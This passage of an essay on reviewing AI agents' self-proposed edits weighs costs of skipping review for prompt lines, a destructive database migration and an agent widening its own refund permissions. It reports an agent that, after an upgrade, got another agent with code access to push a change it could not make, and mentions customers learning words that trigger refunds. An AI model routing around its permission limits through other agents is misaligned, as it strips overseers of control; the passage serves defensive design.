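Small rollout stages can miss rare harms. Suppose the firm sends 20,000 invoices a month, and an edit makes one in a thousand wrong. If 5% of customers get the new version for a month, there is a 37% chance that none of their 1,000 invoices will be wrong. Even if one is wrong, the customer has to notice and complain.

It also helps to decide in advance what will count as failure. Vercel agreed beforehand to stop its experiment if the share of reverted changes rose above 5.1%, three times the usual rate. Before letting its agent approve anything, it also kept the labels hidden from engineers during about three weeks of adjustments, then made them visible.

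### Three edits at the billing firm

The new prompt line about running the full test suite is the best case for adopting an edit without human review. The gate measures the line's main effect far more accurately than a reviewer could guess it, and the firm can remove the line in seconds. Suppose 30% of accepted prompt edits are slightly harmful, each harmful edit costs the firm $200 before someone removes it, and a reviewer would catch one in ten of them. Review would then save an average of $6 per accepted edit, which is less than the cost of interrupting an engineer.

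But a prompt edit can also change the agent's permissions, as when a line such as "issue the refund without asking" is added to a file of otherwise harmless advice. The firm can safely skip reading prompt edits only if the program itself enforces the important limits, so that no wording can remove them. Otherwise a model should at least scan each new line and pass the doubtful ones to a person.

An agent proposes a database migration that merges two discount columns into one and deletes the originals. Every test passes, but the firm's test database has no invoices from before 2015, when the second column meant something else.

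The firm can restore the old code, but it can recover the deleted columns only from a backup, which would lack any invoices sent since it was made. Such harm is rare but large. If 1% of these edits go wrong at a cost of $200,000 each, and a reviewer would notice half of the bad ones, reviewing an edit prevents $1,000 of harm on average, well above the cost of an hour or two of an engineer's time.

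The two-person factory shows what such a review can look like. An owner approves every database change, and automatic checks confirm that the change won't break the version of the program still running. The team then rehearses the migration on a restored copy of the live database. For the billing firm, that copy would include the old invoices. About 40 queries count the rows the migration will affect, and a person looks at the counts before it runs on the live database. An engineer who expected 40,000 rows and sees 52,000 can tell that something is wrong without finding the error in the code. The firm can also make the change easier to undo by adding the new column first and deleting the old ones a few months later.

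An agent proposes a change to its permissions that would let it issue refunds without a clerk's confirmation. It completes more tasks because it no longer has to wait, so the gate records a large and real gain. But the risk comes from requests that aren't in the selection set, such as one from a customer who has learned which words produce a refund. The firm can withdraw the permission later, but it may not get the money back.

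Quick human approval is weak protection here too, since few reviewers found the unfamiliar flaw in the holiday code. The reviewer needs to answer a specific question: what could someone who controlled the agent's instructions do with this access, including through other agents? Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that could investigate outages but not change code. After a model upgrade, it asked another agent that could change code to push the fix. Human review stopped the change.

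The billing firm could therefore prevent the proposer from changing permissions and have a person grant them instead. If it wants the faster refunds, it could start with limits of $20 per refund and $500 a day, enforce them in the payment system rather than the prompt, and have a clerk check the first few hundred refunds.
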